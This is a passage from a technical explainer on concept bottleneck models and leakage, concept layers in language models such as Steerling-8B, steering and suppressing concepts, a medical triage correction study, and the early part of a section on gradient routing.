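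| Post-hoc bottleneck | 69.0% → 83.5% | 48.9% → 29.3% |
| Post-hoc with residual channel | 71.8% → 88.1% | 70.7% → 77.2% |
| Concept embedding model | 76.7% → 98.8% | 74.4% → 92.1% |

With the short list, replacing the post-hoc bottleneck's concept scores with true values made it much less accurate. Its concept scores were poor. When shown one bird with an attribute and one without, it scored the bird with the attribute higher only 63% of the time, compared with 90% for the joint bottleneck and 50% for guessing. It did far better on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, where correcting the concept scores raised its accuracy from 90.3% to 99.4%. A post-hoc bottleneck may therefore be a low-effort option when the original network already represents the concepts well, but a developer has to check that it does.

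Concept embedding models have the best figures in the table, but they have a less visible drawback. An operator reads p, while the predictor uses the vectors, which can hold much more information than p. Residual channels have a similar drawback. Koh and colleagues point out that a direct path from image to answer may carry information about the concept an expert is correcting, so the correction may not fully change how that concept affects the answer.

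### How extra information gets into a concept score

Leakage can occur even in a plain bottleneck with no residual channel. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a dataset of handwritten digits that had no 4s or 5s and equal numbers of odd and even digits. The researchers trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both concepts were false for every image, so they gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even, and a predictor that used them should have been right 50% of the time.

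The researchers trained the encoder on the concepts alone and froze it. They then trained a predictor to tell odd from even using the encoder's two probabilities, and it was right 69% of the time.

The extra information came from the size of the probabilities. A concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". A handwritten 9 often resembles a 4 more than a 0 does, so the encoder might give the 9 a probability of 0.02 and the 0 a probability of 0.0001. Both round to "no", but the difference helps identify the digit, and the predictor learns to use it. When Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the two concepts with arbitrary, meaningless ones, the scores still leaked, and the leakage grew with the number of concepts.

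Joint training makes the problem much worse, because the task loss then rewards the encoder for leaking. Margeloiu and colleagues tested this by training knee models with only one finding in the bottleneck. For one finding, a predictor that used its true value had an error of 0.80. The independent and sequential models had similar errors, 0.79 and 0.75. The joint model's error was only 0.44, close to the 0.42 it reached with all ten findings, so a single number labelled as one clinical finding carried nearly all the model's information about the grade.

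Margeloiu and colleagues also looked at which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept score. The score for wing pattern depended on the whole bird, in independent models as well as joint ones. They caution that the tools they used may not suit bottlenecks. Another possible explanation is that every bird of a species has the same recorded wing pattern, so an encoder can predict the pattern accurately from any feature that reveals the species, without using the wing.

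The obvious remedy for leakage is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the predictor. Researchers call rounded concepts *hard* and unrounded ones *soft*. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tests both on artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the answer. Soft concepts gave high accuracy, which could only have come from leakage, while hard concepts reduced it to about 50%, the level expected without leakage. But rounding makes predictions less accurate, according to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), and it doesn't always prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts could together carry a surprising amount of information, because each yes or no narrows down what the image could be.

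### Why a true value can make the answer worse

Another invented example shows how leakage interferes with correction. Two species, A and B, both have black wings, so the true value of "black wings" is 1 for both. A jointly trained encoder gives A a score of 0.95 and B a score of 0.75. Both scores round to "yes", so the encoder's concept accuracy is perfect. The predictor has learned to classify any score above 0.85 as A, so its answers are perfect too.

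Now an expert confirms that a bird of species B has black wings and sets the score to 1. The predictor then classifies the bird as A. The expert's value is correct, but it erases the difference between 0.95 and 0.75, which was the predictor's only way to tell the two species apart. If the expert did this for every bird and the species were equally common, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues saw a similar effect in their animal experiment. With only a tenth of the animal attributes available, their joint bottleneck was 76.3% accurate before correction. Its accuracy fell steadily to 69.6% as they filled in more of the true attributes.

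Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) report a more extreme case in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. They trained two joint bottlenecks on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both got every concept and every answer right, so the usual accuracy scores did not distinguish them. When the researchers put in the true values of all six concepts, the λ = 0.1 model's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the λ = 0.01 model's fell to about 33%.

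### Scoring leakage

Parisini and colleagues propose two scores that compare what a concept unit reveals with what the true concept would reveal. Both use mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. Entropy, H(b), is the total uncertainty about b. The *concepts-task leakage* of concept i is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

If the true concept removes 20% of the uncertainty about the answer and the model's unit removes 70%, the score is the difference, 0.5. A negative difference means the unit has learned its concept badly, which isn't leakage, so the formula sets the score to zero.

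The *interconcept leakage* score makes the same comparison for two concepts:

ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Tumour grade (how aggressive the cells look) and tumour stage (how far the cancer has spread) are often correlated, so a grade unit should carry some information about stage. If it carries more than the true grade does, it may be combining two findings that doctors need to judge separately.

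To test whether the scores predict lost accuracy, Parisini and colleagues trained 60 or 70 models on each of six artificial datasets and measured how much accuracy each model lost to leakage after full correction. Across the datasets, the correlation between this loss and concepts-task leakage ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, and the correlation with interconcept leakage ranged from 0.48 to 0.86. These results are useful but less decisive than the paper suggests. It describes the concepts-task correlation as significant on all six datasets, but on one of them the p-value is 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Concepts-task leakage beat an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, on every dataset, but interconcept leakage beat it on only three, although the paper states that both did so consistently. Both scores are also calculated from concepts singly or in pairs, so they could miss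 information spread across many units, which is how Mahinpei and colleagues' hard concepts leaked.

The scores are more useful for identifying the causes of leakage. Leakage increased when λ was small, when the concept list was incomplete, and when the predictor was too simple for the task. It also increased when the concept values were more flexible than the labels, as when a model uses unbounded logits for yes-or-no concepts. Raising λ reduced leakage up to a point but never eliminated it in soft models, and very high values made the task harder to learn.

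Parisini and colleagues derive a check that a developer can run before building the full model. The developer trains a predictor on the *true* concepts and measures its accuracy. If even a complex predictor does badly, the list of concepts is incomplete, and they advise against using a bottleneck unless the developer can add the missing concepts. If a complex predictor does well but a linear one does badly, using a linear predictor in the full model would encourage leakage.

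Hard concepts reduce accuracy only slightly when the concept list is complete and the predictor is flexible enough. In these experiments, soft models were clearly more accurate only when the predictor was too simple. On one version of the shapes task, for example, soft models scored 99.8% and hard models scored 85.4%.

Correcting all the concepts on held-out data is a simpler test. A fall in accuracy is a sure sign of leakage, but a rise doesn't rule it out. Concept embedding models usually respond well to correction, yet Parisini and colleagues found leakage in them at every setting they tried. Faithful vectors for a yes-or-no concept should form two clusters, one for each value, but these vectors also clustered by the final answer and by the values of other concepts. Stronger concept training increased the mixing between concepts.

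### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Leaked information also does harm when the images in use differ from those in training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues added specks of random noise, which a person can easily ignore, to test photographs. With every concept corrected, a concept embedding model scored 98.9% on clean animal pictures but only 44.8% on noisy ones. The plain joint bottleneck scored 99.5% on both.

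In the plain bottleneck, correcting a concept sets its unit to a fixed value, such as 1 for "striped". Once the expert has corrected every unit, nothing from the noisy image reaches the predictor. In a concept embedding model, a correction only chooses between two vectors that the encoder computed from the noisy image, so the distorted information stays in the model however many concepts the expert corrects. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*. It also affects models with residual channels. When the hybrid bottleneck had a quarter of the bird attributes, correcting all of them gave 24.3% accuracy on noisy images, against 87.5% on clean ones.

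Their remedy, called MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part and a part that depends on the image:

v⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x)

The fixed part v⁺ is the same for every image that contains the concept. The residual r⁺(x) carries other information the model uses from the particular image. H(p) is the model's uncertainty about the concept, on a scale from 0 to 1. At p = 0.99 the residual keeps 92% of its strength, at p = 0.9 it keeps 53%, and at p = 0.5 it disappears. Models tend to be less certain about unfamiliar images, so the gate weakens the residual when it is most likely to do harm.

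Training also prepares the model to work without the residual. It drops residuals at random and adds a loss that penalises wrong answers when the predictor receives only the fixed vectors for the true concepts.

When the models used a quarter of the bird attributes and all of these were corrected, MixCEM identified 90.4% of birds in noisy images, compared with 79.6% for the plain joint bottleneck and 44.6% for the concept embedding model. MixCEM also did well on clean images, at 96.6%, so it got most of the benefit of leakage with much less of the harm.

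MixCEM still needs an expert's help. Before any correction, it identified only 11.6% of the birds in noisy images, and after an expert corrected 40% of the available attribute groups, it identified 40.7%. The gate also relies on the model being unsure when it is wrong, so a confident mistake on a strange image would let the residual through. If an image is too damaged for the expert to tell whether a concept is present, the expert can't correct that concept.

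### The case for allowing some leakage

MixCEM deliberately keeps some leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), who also helped to develop concept embedding models, argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that researchers should not try to eliminate it. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a bottleneck that passes only the listed concepts will then be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it supplies what the concept list lacks and stays separate from the part of the model that an expert changes.

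To encourage this, the paper adds a training loss that penalises the predictor's wrong answers when every concept is set to its true value. In the black-winged birds example, a model that told the species apart by scores of 0.95 and 0.75 would do badly, because both scores would become 1. It would have to encode the difference between the species somewhere that a correction doesn't overwrite.

The main test used 22 of the 112 bird attributes and a hybrid bottleneck with 500 unlabelled units, which left ample room for leakage. With the extra loss, the hybrid model identified 73.3% of birds before correction, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck with almost no leakage. The two models predicted the attributes about equally well, and the hybrid became more accurate as the simulated expert corrected its attribute predictions. A similar hybrid without the extra loss had barely responded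 to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units that each model weighted most heavily for each species. The leaky and independent models shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, so by this measure the leaky model used the named concepts in much the same way. Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

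This is a strong argument for an operator who wants to correct a model. Corrections can still work despite leakage, and the loss term that keeps them working adds only about 10% to the training time of a concept embedding model.

The argument is weaker for someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer. The gain of 26 percentage points over the independent model presumably comes from unnamed information, and an overlap among the five largest weights doesn't measure how much the 500 unlabelled units contribute together. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, no bottleneck can fully explain its predictions. But a bottleneck without leakage uses only its listed concepts. An incomplete list makes it less accurate, but a user can still trace each answer, including the wrong ones, back to those concepts.

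The paper acknowledges that leakage may cause problems on unfamiliar images and may help a model learn misleading shortcuts, but it sets shortcuts aside as a general problem of neural networks. A hospital choosing a model can't ignore them so easily. If its list of findings is nearly complete, as with knee arthritis, it loses little accuracy by using hard concepts and can see which findings each grade is based on. If the list is poor, it has to choose between a less accurate model and a more accurate one that it can correct but only partly interpret.

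### Practice in 2026

Developers have no agreed way to make that choice. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, 50 of them from 2025, and found no dominant training method and no standard test for leakage. Most models use continuous concept values, which leak more readily than yes-or-no ones. Most of the work is on classifying images, although some researchers have begun to build bottlenecks into language models.

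A low value for the concept "outdoors" can mean that the model found little evidence of an outdoor scene, found evidence against one, or couldn't tell. An operator who sets the value to zero may intend one of these meanings while the predictor has learned another.

The largest gap in the evidence is how well the handle works for the people who are supposed to use it. Nearly all the gains from correction described here come from programs that copy true values from a dataset. Real experts get tired, disagree with one another, and may trust a wrong concept value because the model displays it. Knab and colleagues report that user studies are still scarce and often ask whether the concept names make sense to people rather than whether the model helps them make better decisions.

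## Putting a concept bottleneck into a language model

A bottleneck for grading knees can work with ten concepts because the grade depends on those ten findings. A language model has to predict the next token in any kind of text. To continue "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 18", it has to produce the digits 67, and a unit for "biography" or "history of chemistry" can't supply them. Grammar, spelling, proper names and code indentation also affect which token comes next, and nobody has a list of named concepts that covers all this. A model that could pass only listed concepts to its output would either predict badly or, like the leaky classifiers, encode the missing information in its concept values.

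Designers therefore add unlabelled units, as in the hybrid bottleneck for bird photographs. The more the prediction depends on these units, the less an operator can control it through the labelled ones.

### Bottlenecks for sorting text and designing proteins

Sorting text into a few categories is the easier case. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) describe CB-LLM, a way to add a concept layer to an existing language model. For classification, they asked ChatGPT to list concepts typical of each category, which gave 208 to 476 concepts per dataset. They then used a small model to score how similar in meaning each training text was to each concept. They trained the concept layer to match those scores and added a linear predictor that relies on few concepts at a time.

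Their classifiers came within 0.6 percentage points of an ordinary fine-tuned model on all four datasets and slightly beat it on two. They classified 98.1% of Yelp reviews correctly, against 97.8% for the ordinary model. But to get these results, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the concept came from the list for a category other than the text's own. Without this correction, accuracy on the Yelp reviews was 93.1%. The correction uses the right answer to edit the concept labels, so a negative review that praises the service gets a zero for "good service". As with the birds that all received their species' typical attributes, this makes the category easier to predict but the concept labels less accurate for individual texts.

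Sun and colleagues also built versions that generate text, including a chatbot that detects toxic requests, and report that these perform as well as ordinary models.

Proteins are a more favourable subject for generation. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each written as a letter, so a language model can learn to fill in hidden letters. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained such models with 718 concepts, including molecular weight and how strongly the protein repels water. One branch of the network predicts the concept values for the whole protein, another produces an unlabelled list of numbers for each hidden letter, and a single linear layer combines the two. The training loss penalises wrong letters, as usual, but also wrong concept values and overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts.

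To test control, the researchers hid 5% of a protein's letters and had the model try to raise or lower one of 14 properties. The bottleneck model with 150 million weights moved the property in the right direction 98.1% of the time. A conventional model given the desired properties as extra input, with the hidden letters chosen by the same method, did so 80.4% of the time. The bottleneck model's average change was also about three times as large, but it was somewhat worse at predicting hidden letters. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely letters it was choosing between, was 3.20, compared with 2.74 for the conventional model.

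This is good evidence that a concept layer can control generation. However, software can calculate all 14 properties from the finished sequence, so the training labels and the check on whether an intervention worked are both exact. Software can't calculate in the same way whether a paragraph is sarcastic or concerns tenancy law.

### The concept list for Steerling-8B

Aya Ismail, the first author of the protein paper, co-founded Guide Labs, which applied a similar design to ordinary text. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model with eight billion weights, trained from scratch on 1.35 trillion tokens. During training, a random share of the tokens is hidden and the model predicts the hidden ones. When generating text, it works in blocks of 64 tokens and can fill in several positions in a block at once. The concept layer doesn't require a diffusion model, and Guide Labs also tested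 it in smaller models that predict one token after another.

To get a list of concepts, the company had a language model tag 44 million short passages. It grouped the 14 million distinct tags by meaning, discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. This left 33,732 concepts. About 33,600 describe what a text is about, roughly 80 describe tone, 38 cover references to demographic groups, and eight concern alignment. A smaller model then labelled 11 billion passages of training text.

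Guide Labs had human raters check some of the names. The raters saw only the words most strongly associated with a concept and scored how well different names fitted them. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. The comparison covered only 34 concepts, and it tested the names against the labelled text rather than the units of the trained model. A language model judged whether the words each unit promotes match its name, and the average score was 3.77 out of 5.

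### Splitting the hidden state into three parts

Steerling-8B has 32 ordinary layers, which produce a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers for each token. The concept layer sits between these layers and the output head.

Each labelled concept i has its own list of 4,096 numbers, the vector Kᵢ, which stays the same for every text. A small network reads h and gives the concept an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1. The labelled part of the hidden state is the sum

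k̂ = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + kₙKₙ

Another small network does the same for 101,196 unlabelled units, with activations uⱼ and vectors Uⱼ, and their sum is û. Whatever remains is the residual:

ε = h − k̂ − û

The output head receives k̂ + û + ε. It gives each token y in the vocabulary a score by multiplying this vector, entry by entry, with a fixed vector W_y and adding up the results. Because this operation is linear, the score splits into one term for each concept:

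score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

These are the contributions φ and the remainder ρ in Guide Labs' argument for built-in explanations. In the final version, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled units contribute at each position, which keeps the list short enough to read.

### The four losses

The *language-modelling loss* penalises wrong predictions of hidden tokens, as in any diffusion language model.

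The *concept loss* compares the labelled units with the labels. A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not where, so Guide Labs first calculates the probability that it occurs at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k at token 1)(1 − k at token 2)…

For a passage of three tokens with activations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.71. A single token with a high activation is enough to make P high, which suits a passage that mentions a landlord only once. The loss treats an unlabelled concept as absent, although the labelling model may have missed it.

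The *reconstruction loss* trains the unlabelled units to reproduce what is left of h after subtracting the vectors of the concepts labelled as present. If the unlabelled units did this perfectly and the labelled units were also correct, the residual would be zero.

The *independence loss* discourages the unlabelled units from duplicating the labelled ones. It measures how much k̂ and û rise and fall together across many tokens, and it detects only linear relationships. Neither this loss nor the reconstruction loss changes the labelled units or the 32 layers below.

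The language-modelling loss can also make the labelled units leak. To limit this, Guide Labs sometimes put the labels' own values into the concept layer instead of the model's predictions. It used the labels' values all the time at the start and half the time for much of pretraining. When it reduced that share to zero early in training a smaller model, the score for how well units matched their names stalled near 2.6, compared with about 3.7 otherwise. The company reduced the share to zero in mid-training, which covered a further 150 billion tokens after pretraining, because the model has no labels when it is in use. From then on, the design resembles joint training, with the same incentive to leak.

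### An example with three concepts

In this invented example, the hidden state has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the model is choosing between "landlord" and "bank". The output vectors are (2, 1) for "landlord" and (1, 2) for "bank". Two labelled concepts and one unlabelled unit are active.

| Part | Activation × vector | Adds to "landlord" | Adds to "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law | 0.8 × (2, 0) = (1.6, 0) | 3.2 | 1.6 |
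| Money | 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Unlabelled unit | 0.2 × (1, 1) = (0.2, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | (2, 1) | **5.0** | **4.0** |

If these were the only two words, the model would choose "landlord" with 73% probability. Switching off only "tenancy law" reduces the scores to 1.8 and 2.4, and the probability of "landlord" falls to 35%.

### What the exact sum guarantees

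The total in the middle column is (2, 1), the hidden state the example started with. The total matches the original hidden state for every input, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. Guide Labs says in an appendix that the output head receives the original hidden state unchanged. Information can therefore reach the output without passing through any concept, so the layer isn't a bottleneck in Koh and colleagues' sense.

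*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version with no residual, in which every prediction had to go through labelled or unlabelled units. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, levelled off at around 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it. The loss without the residual also stayed well above the loss with it throughout training. The company kept the residual in Steerling-8B. To discourage the model from depending on it, the company dropped it at random during training, 10% of the time in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, but the residual is always present when the model is used.

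With a residual, even randomly chosen vectors with invented names would add up exactly to the hidden state. The sum is useful only if the units match their names and the residual is small, and both have to be measured.

Guide Labs measures the second with a score called concept contribution. For each prediction, the score is the share of the total contribution, counted in absolute size, that comes from labelled and unlabelled concepts rather than the residual. Steerling-8B's average is 87.6%. In the example, the score for "landlord" is (3.7 + 0.6) / 5.0 = 86%. If the labelled concepts had added only 0.5 and the unlabelled unit 3.8, the score would still have been 86%, even though most of the prediction would have come from a unit whose meaning an operator didn't know. Because the published figure combines labelled and unlabelled contributions, it doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour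 goes through named concepts.

Editing a unit works only if the software holds the old residual fixed. If the software recalculates the residual after an operator switches off "tenancy law", the residual grows by exactly the (1.6, 0) that the operator removed, and the scores return to 5.0 and 4.0. Even with the residual fixed, the edit comes after all 32 layers have finished, and those layers may already have used the idea of tenancy to shape the rest of the hidden state, including the unlabelled part.

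### The cost of the concept layer

The layer's size depends mainly on the number of concepts and grows more slowly than the rest of the model. It makes up 89% of the total when added to a model of about 10 million weights, but only 4% of Steerling-8B. Guide Labs projects that it will make up less than 1% of the largest models if the number of concepts stays the same.

A small layer could still make the model worse. To check, the company trained models with and without it, from about 10 million to several billion weights, at four levels of compute for each design. It fitted curves to the results and concluded that the layer worsens performance by a small, fixed amount regardless of scale.

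The fits are too uncertain to be strong evidence for this. One fitted exponent describes how quickly the best model size grows with compute. Adding the layer raised it from 0.528 to 0.621 in models that predict one token after another, but lowered it from 0.632 to 0.503 in diffusion models, where the 90% intervals overlap. (An appendix gives the last figure as 0.686 in its text and 0.503 in its table.) The curves also imply that with unlimited compute, models with the layer would reach a much lower loss, 1.19 rather than 1.86 for the next-token models. Guide Labs doesn't claim that a concept layer makes models better. It points out that the long concept list handicaps the smallest models, which makes later improvement look steeper. This probably distorts the estimate of the final loss too.

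The curves, fitted only to the small models, predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well. They gave 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, even though Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of the small models. Such predictions help a developer plan a larger model with a concept layer. The paper doesn't show how much better Steerling-8B would have been without the layer, because it compares the model with other organisations' models and not with an identical model that lacks the layer.

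Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% across seven benchmarks, about 11% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. Guide Labs rounds this gap to 10%. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B did better than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but much worse than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%).

Several things besides the concept layer affect this comparison. Guide Labs hid too many tokens late in pretraining, which lowered scores on general knowledge. It also included too little mathematics and code. Mid-training partly corrected these problems, raising the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4%. The benchmarks rule out a severe loss of performance from the concept layer, but they can't measure a moderate one.

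The company also reports that all four of its interpretability measures improved with compute, including how well units matched their names. Individual models varied a good deal, though, and the fitted curves explained only 50% to 73% of the variation.

### Adding and suppressing a concept

To make Steerling-8B write about a concept, an operator could raise its unit in the concept layer. Guide Labs does something else. It takes the concept's vector, rescales it to length 1, and adds it to the hidden state in a chosen layer and every layer after that:

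h ← h + γe

Here e is the rescaled vector and γ is the strength. The software adds the vector only at positions the model hasn't yet filled in. This is the activation steering used on ordinary models, except that the model learned the direction in training, so it doesn't have to be estimated afterwards. Adding the vector early lets the later layers work the concept into a sentence. The software also adjusts γ so that the largest effect on any token's score is the same for every concept.

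Suppression has changed since the first release. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, described removing a concept's contribution directly in the concept layer. The later paper combines two other interventions. One uses a negative γ to push the hidden state away from the concept. The other acts on the output by lowering the score of each token v that the concept promotes:

score(v) ← score(v) − s · max(0, e·W_v)

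where s is the strength. The "max" is there because plain subtraction also *raises* the score of any token the concept counts against. When Guide Labs suppressed a concept for publishing without it, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely.

So the recommended way to suppress a concept is no longer to switch off its unit, although the exact sum seems to make that possible. The output mask also works on vocabulary, so it can make "landlord" and "lease" less likely even where they have nothing to do with tenancy, but may do little about a description of the same dispute in other words. Guide Labs gives examples of suppression, but its steering benchmark tests only whether a concept can be added, and keeping a model off a dangerous subject requires suppression.

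### How well adding a concept works

Nguyen tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. A language model scored how strongly the concept appeared in the text and how well the text read, each from 0 to 2. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

The later paper used 72 randomly chosen concepts and added an important comparison with simply naming and describing the concept in the prompt. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two scores, so it is low if either of them is low.

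| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering produced more of the concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. For about a third of the concepts, the unit stayed near zero however strongly Guide Labs steered. The company says the model had no way to respond to an added concept because none had been added during training.

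A concept layer with an exact sum wasn't enough to make a reliable handle, so mid-training included four short steering phases. Each phase added a concept's vector at tokens labelled with that concept, then rewarded the model for activating the matching unit and for predicting related words. In two shorter runs that differed only in these phases, including them raised the combined score from 1.088 to 1.189 and hardly changed the results on five benchmarks.

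Even so, steering the final model scored about the same as prompting the weaker, pretrained model, and the paper gives no prompting result for the final model. The scores may also be biased towards Guide Labs' concepts, because the language model used as the judge, Mistral Small, also produced the original tags and named the concepts.

### A test on medical triage

Correcting a dangerous mistake is harder than making a model mention landlords. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct such mistakes using 400 patient messages, 144 of which doctors judged to contain a hazard. A doctor wrote 200 of the messages for the study, including 132 of those with hazards, and the other 200 were real messages from patients in a US public insurance programme. The model had to say whether each message needed action, and a program searched its answers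 for phrases such as "call 911". Steerling-8B caught 51 of the 144 hazards.

For each message, the researchers picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, leaving out the message being tested. They fixed those activations at a chosen value while the model wrote its answer. Their best setting was zero, which switched the concepts off. On the doctor-written messages, this corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but broke 25 of 47 correct detections. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 and broke 29, which was not significantly different. Raising the selected concepts to levels typical of the caught hazards did about as badly, correcting 19 and breaking 24.

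Basu and colleagues compared this with three methods applied to another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, after training. One raised the 20 sparse autoencoder features most associated with hazards. The other two, activation patching and a steering vector, were nearly the same, since both added the difference between the average hidden states for caught and missed hazards, in neighbouring layers.

| Model and method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections broken |
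|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activation patching (strength 5) | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector (strength 10) | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

At a strength of 1, patching and the steering vector each broke as many detections as it corrected. At high strength, both corrected more than they broke, but still left about three quarters or more of the missed hazards uncorrected.

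The table doesn't establish that these later methods are better handles than a concept layer. Qwen had been trained to follow instructions, while Nguyen describes Steerling-8B as a base model without that training. The researchers also tested the two successful vectors on the same 144 hazards they had used to build them. Because the comparison counts only hazards, a vector that pushed Qwen to call everything urgent would score well.

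The larger problem is that Steerling-8B was barely doing the task. Among the real messages, it flagged 4 of the 12 hazards and 62 of the 188 harmless messages, or 33% of each, and no handle can make a model act on a distinction it isn't making. With random concepts switched off, it flagged 31% of the hazards it had previously missed and 38% of those it had previously caught, so the new answers had little to do with the old ones. This looks much like asking the model again and getting a fresh guess. The baseline answers were sampled with some randomness, and the study had no condition that sampled a second answer without steering. Some of the 25 broken detections may therefore have nothing to do with the concepts.

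Basu and colleagues suggest that interventions failed because the concept layer contributes so little, noting that 99.92% of activations were below 0.01. That still leaves about 27 active concepts per message, close to the 32 that Guide Labs' final design allows at each position, so sparse activations don't by themselves mean the layer is weak. A more revealing result is that the concepts the researchers chose to steer had nearly the same average activation for caught hazards (0.053) as for missed ones (0.051). Nearly all of Steerling-8B's concepts describe topics, and a message about chest pain has the same topic whether or not the model recommends an ambulance. The study describes the concept list as medical, but only about 8% of it falls under medicine, and it may contain nothing close to "this patient needs help today".

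The researchers' claim that Qwen's hidden states held far more information about hazards than its answers reflected also needs some caution. A probe trained on those states told a hazard from a harmless message in 98% of pairs, while Qwen's answers caught only 45% of hazards. But doctors wrote most of the hazard messages, and most of the harmless ones were real, so a probe that detected only a message's source would be right in about 83% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the researchers scored Qwen's answers with a less strict list of phrases, its detection rate rose to 73%.

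Finally, the study set values in the concept layer and did not try Guide Labs' newer method, which adds a concept's vector in earlier layers. It is still a fair test, because the company's December 2025 post, by Ismail and colleagues, presented setting concept activations, including to zero, as direct control over the variables that determine the output. Repeating the experiment with the newer method and a version of the model that follows instructions, and generating a second unsteered answer for comparison, would help show whether the weak results came from the control method or from the model itself.

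## Confining a capability to chosen weights during pretraining

Gradient routing controls which weights learn a subject. The developer reserves some weights for a labelled subject and prevents labelled examples from changing the rest. If this works, deleting the reserved weights deletes the model's knowledge of that subject. Switching off Steerling-8B's "tenancy law" unit, by contrast, leaves the model's knowledge of tenancy in place, and that knowledge may sit anywhere in the layers below the unit.

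### One update in a tiny network

After each prediction, the training program finds the gradient by working backwards from the loss through every connection in the network. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) added a multiplier to each connection, and this multiplier can differ between examples. A multiplier of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, 0 blocks it, and a negative number reverses it. The multipliers don't affect the prediction, which still uses the whole network.

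An MLP block consists of neurons. Each has incoming weights, through which it reads the hidden state, and outgoing weights, through which it writes its result. The invented network below has just two neurons, with one weight of each kind. Neuron G is for general use and has incoming weight a and outgoing weight b. Neuron R is removable and has weights c and d. For an input x, the network outputs

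ŷ = (a × b + c × d) × x

At the start, a and c are 1, while b and d are 0.5. A labelled virology example has x = 1 and a correct answer of 2, but the network outputs 1, so the error is −1. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight in the same neuron. The program moves each weight by a tenth of its gradient, in the direction that lowers the loss.

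| | a | b | c | d | Output | Output with R deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary update | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Routed update | 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.6 | 1.13 | 0.50 |

The routed update sets the gradients for a and b to zero. Deleting R then gives 0.50, the same as deleting it before the update, so G has learned nothing from the example. After the ordinary update, deleting R leaves some of what the model learned. However, the routed update moves the output only half as far towards the right answer as the ordinary update does.

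### Digits, trees and viruses

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They routed digits 0–4 to the first 16 numbers and digits 5–9 to the last 16. To check the split, they trained a separate decoder to rebuild every digit from the last 16 numbers alone. Its average pixel error was 0.08 on digits 5–9 but 0.32 on digits 0–4, for which it drew nearly the same image every time.

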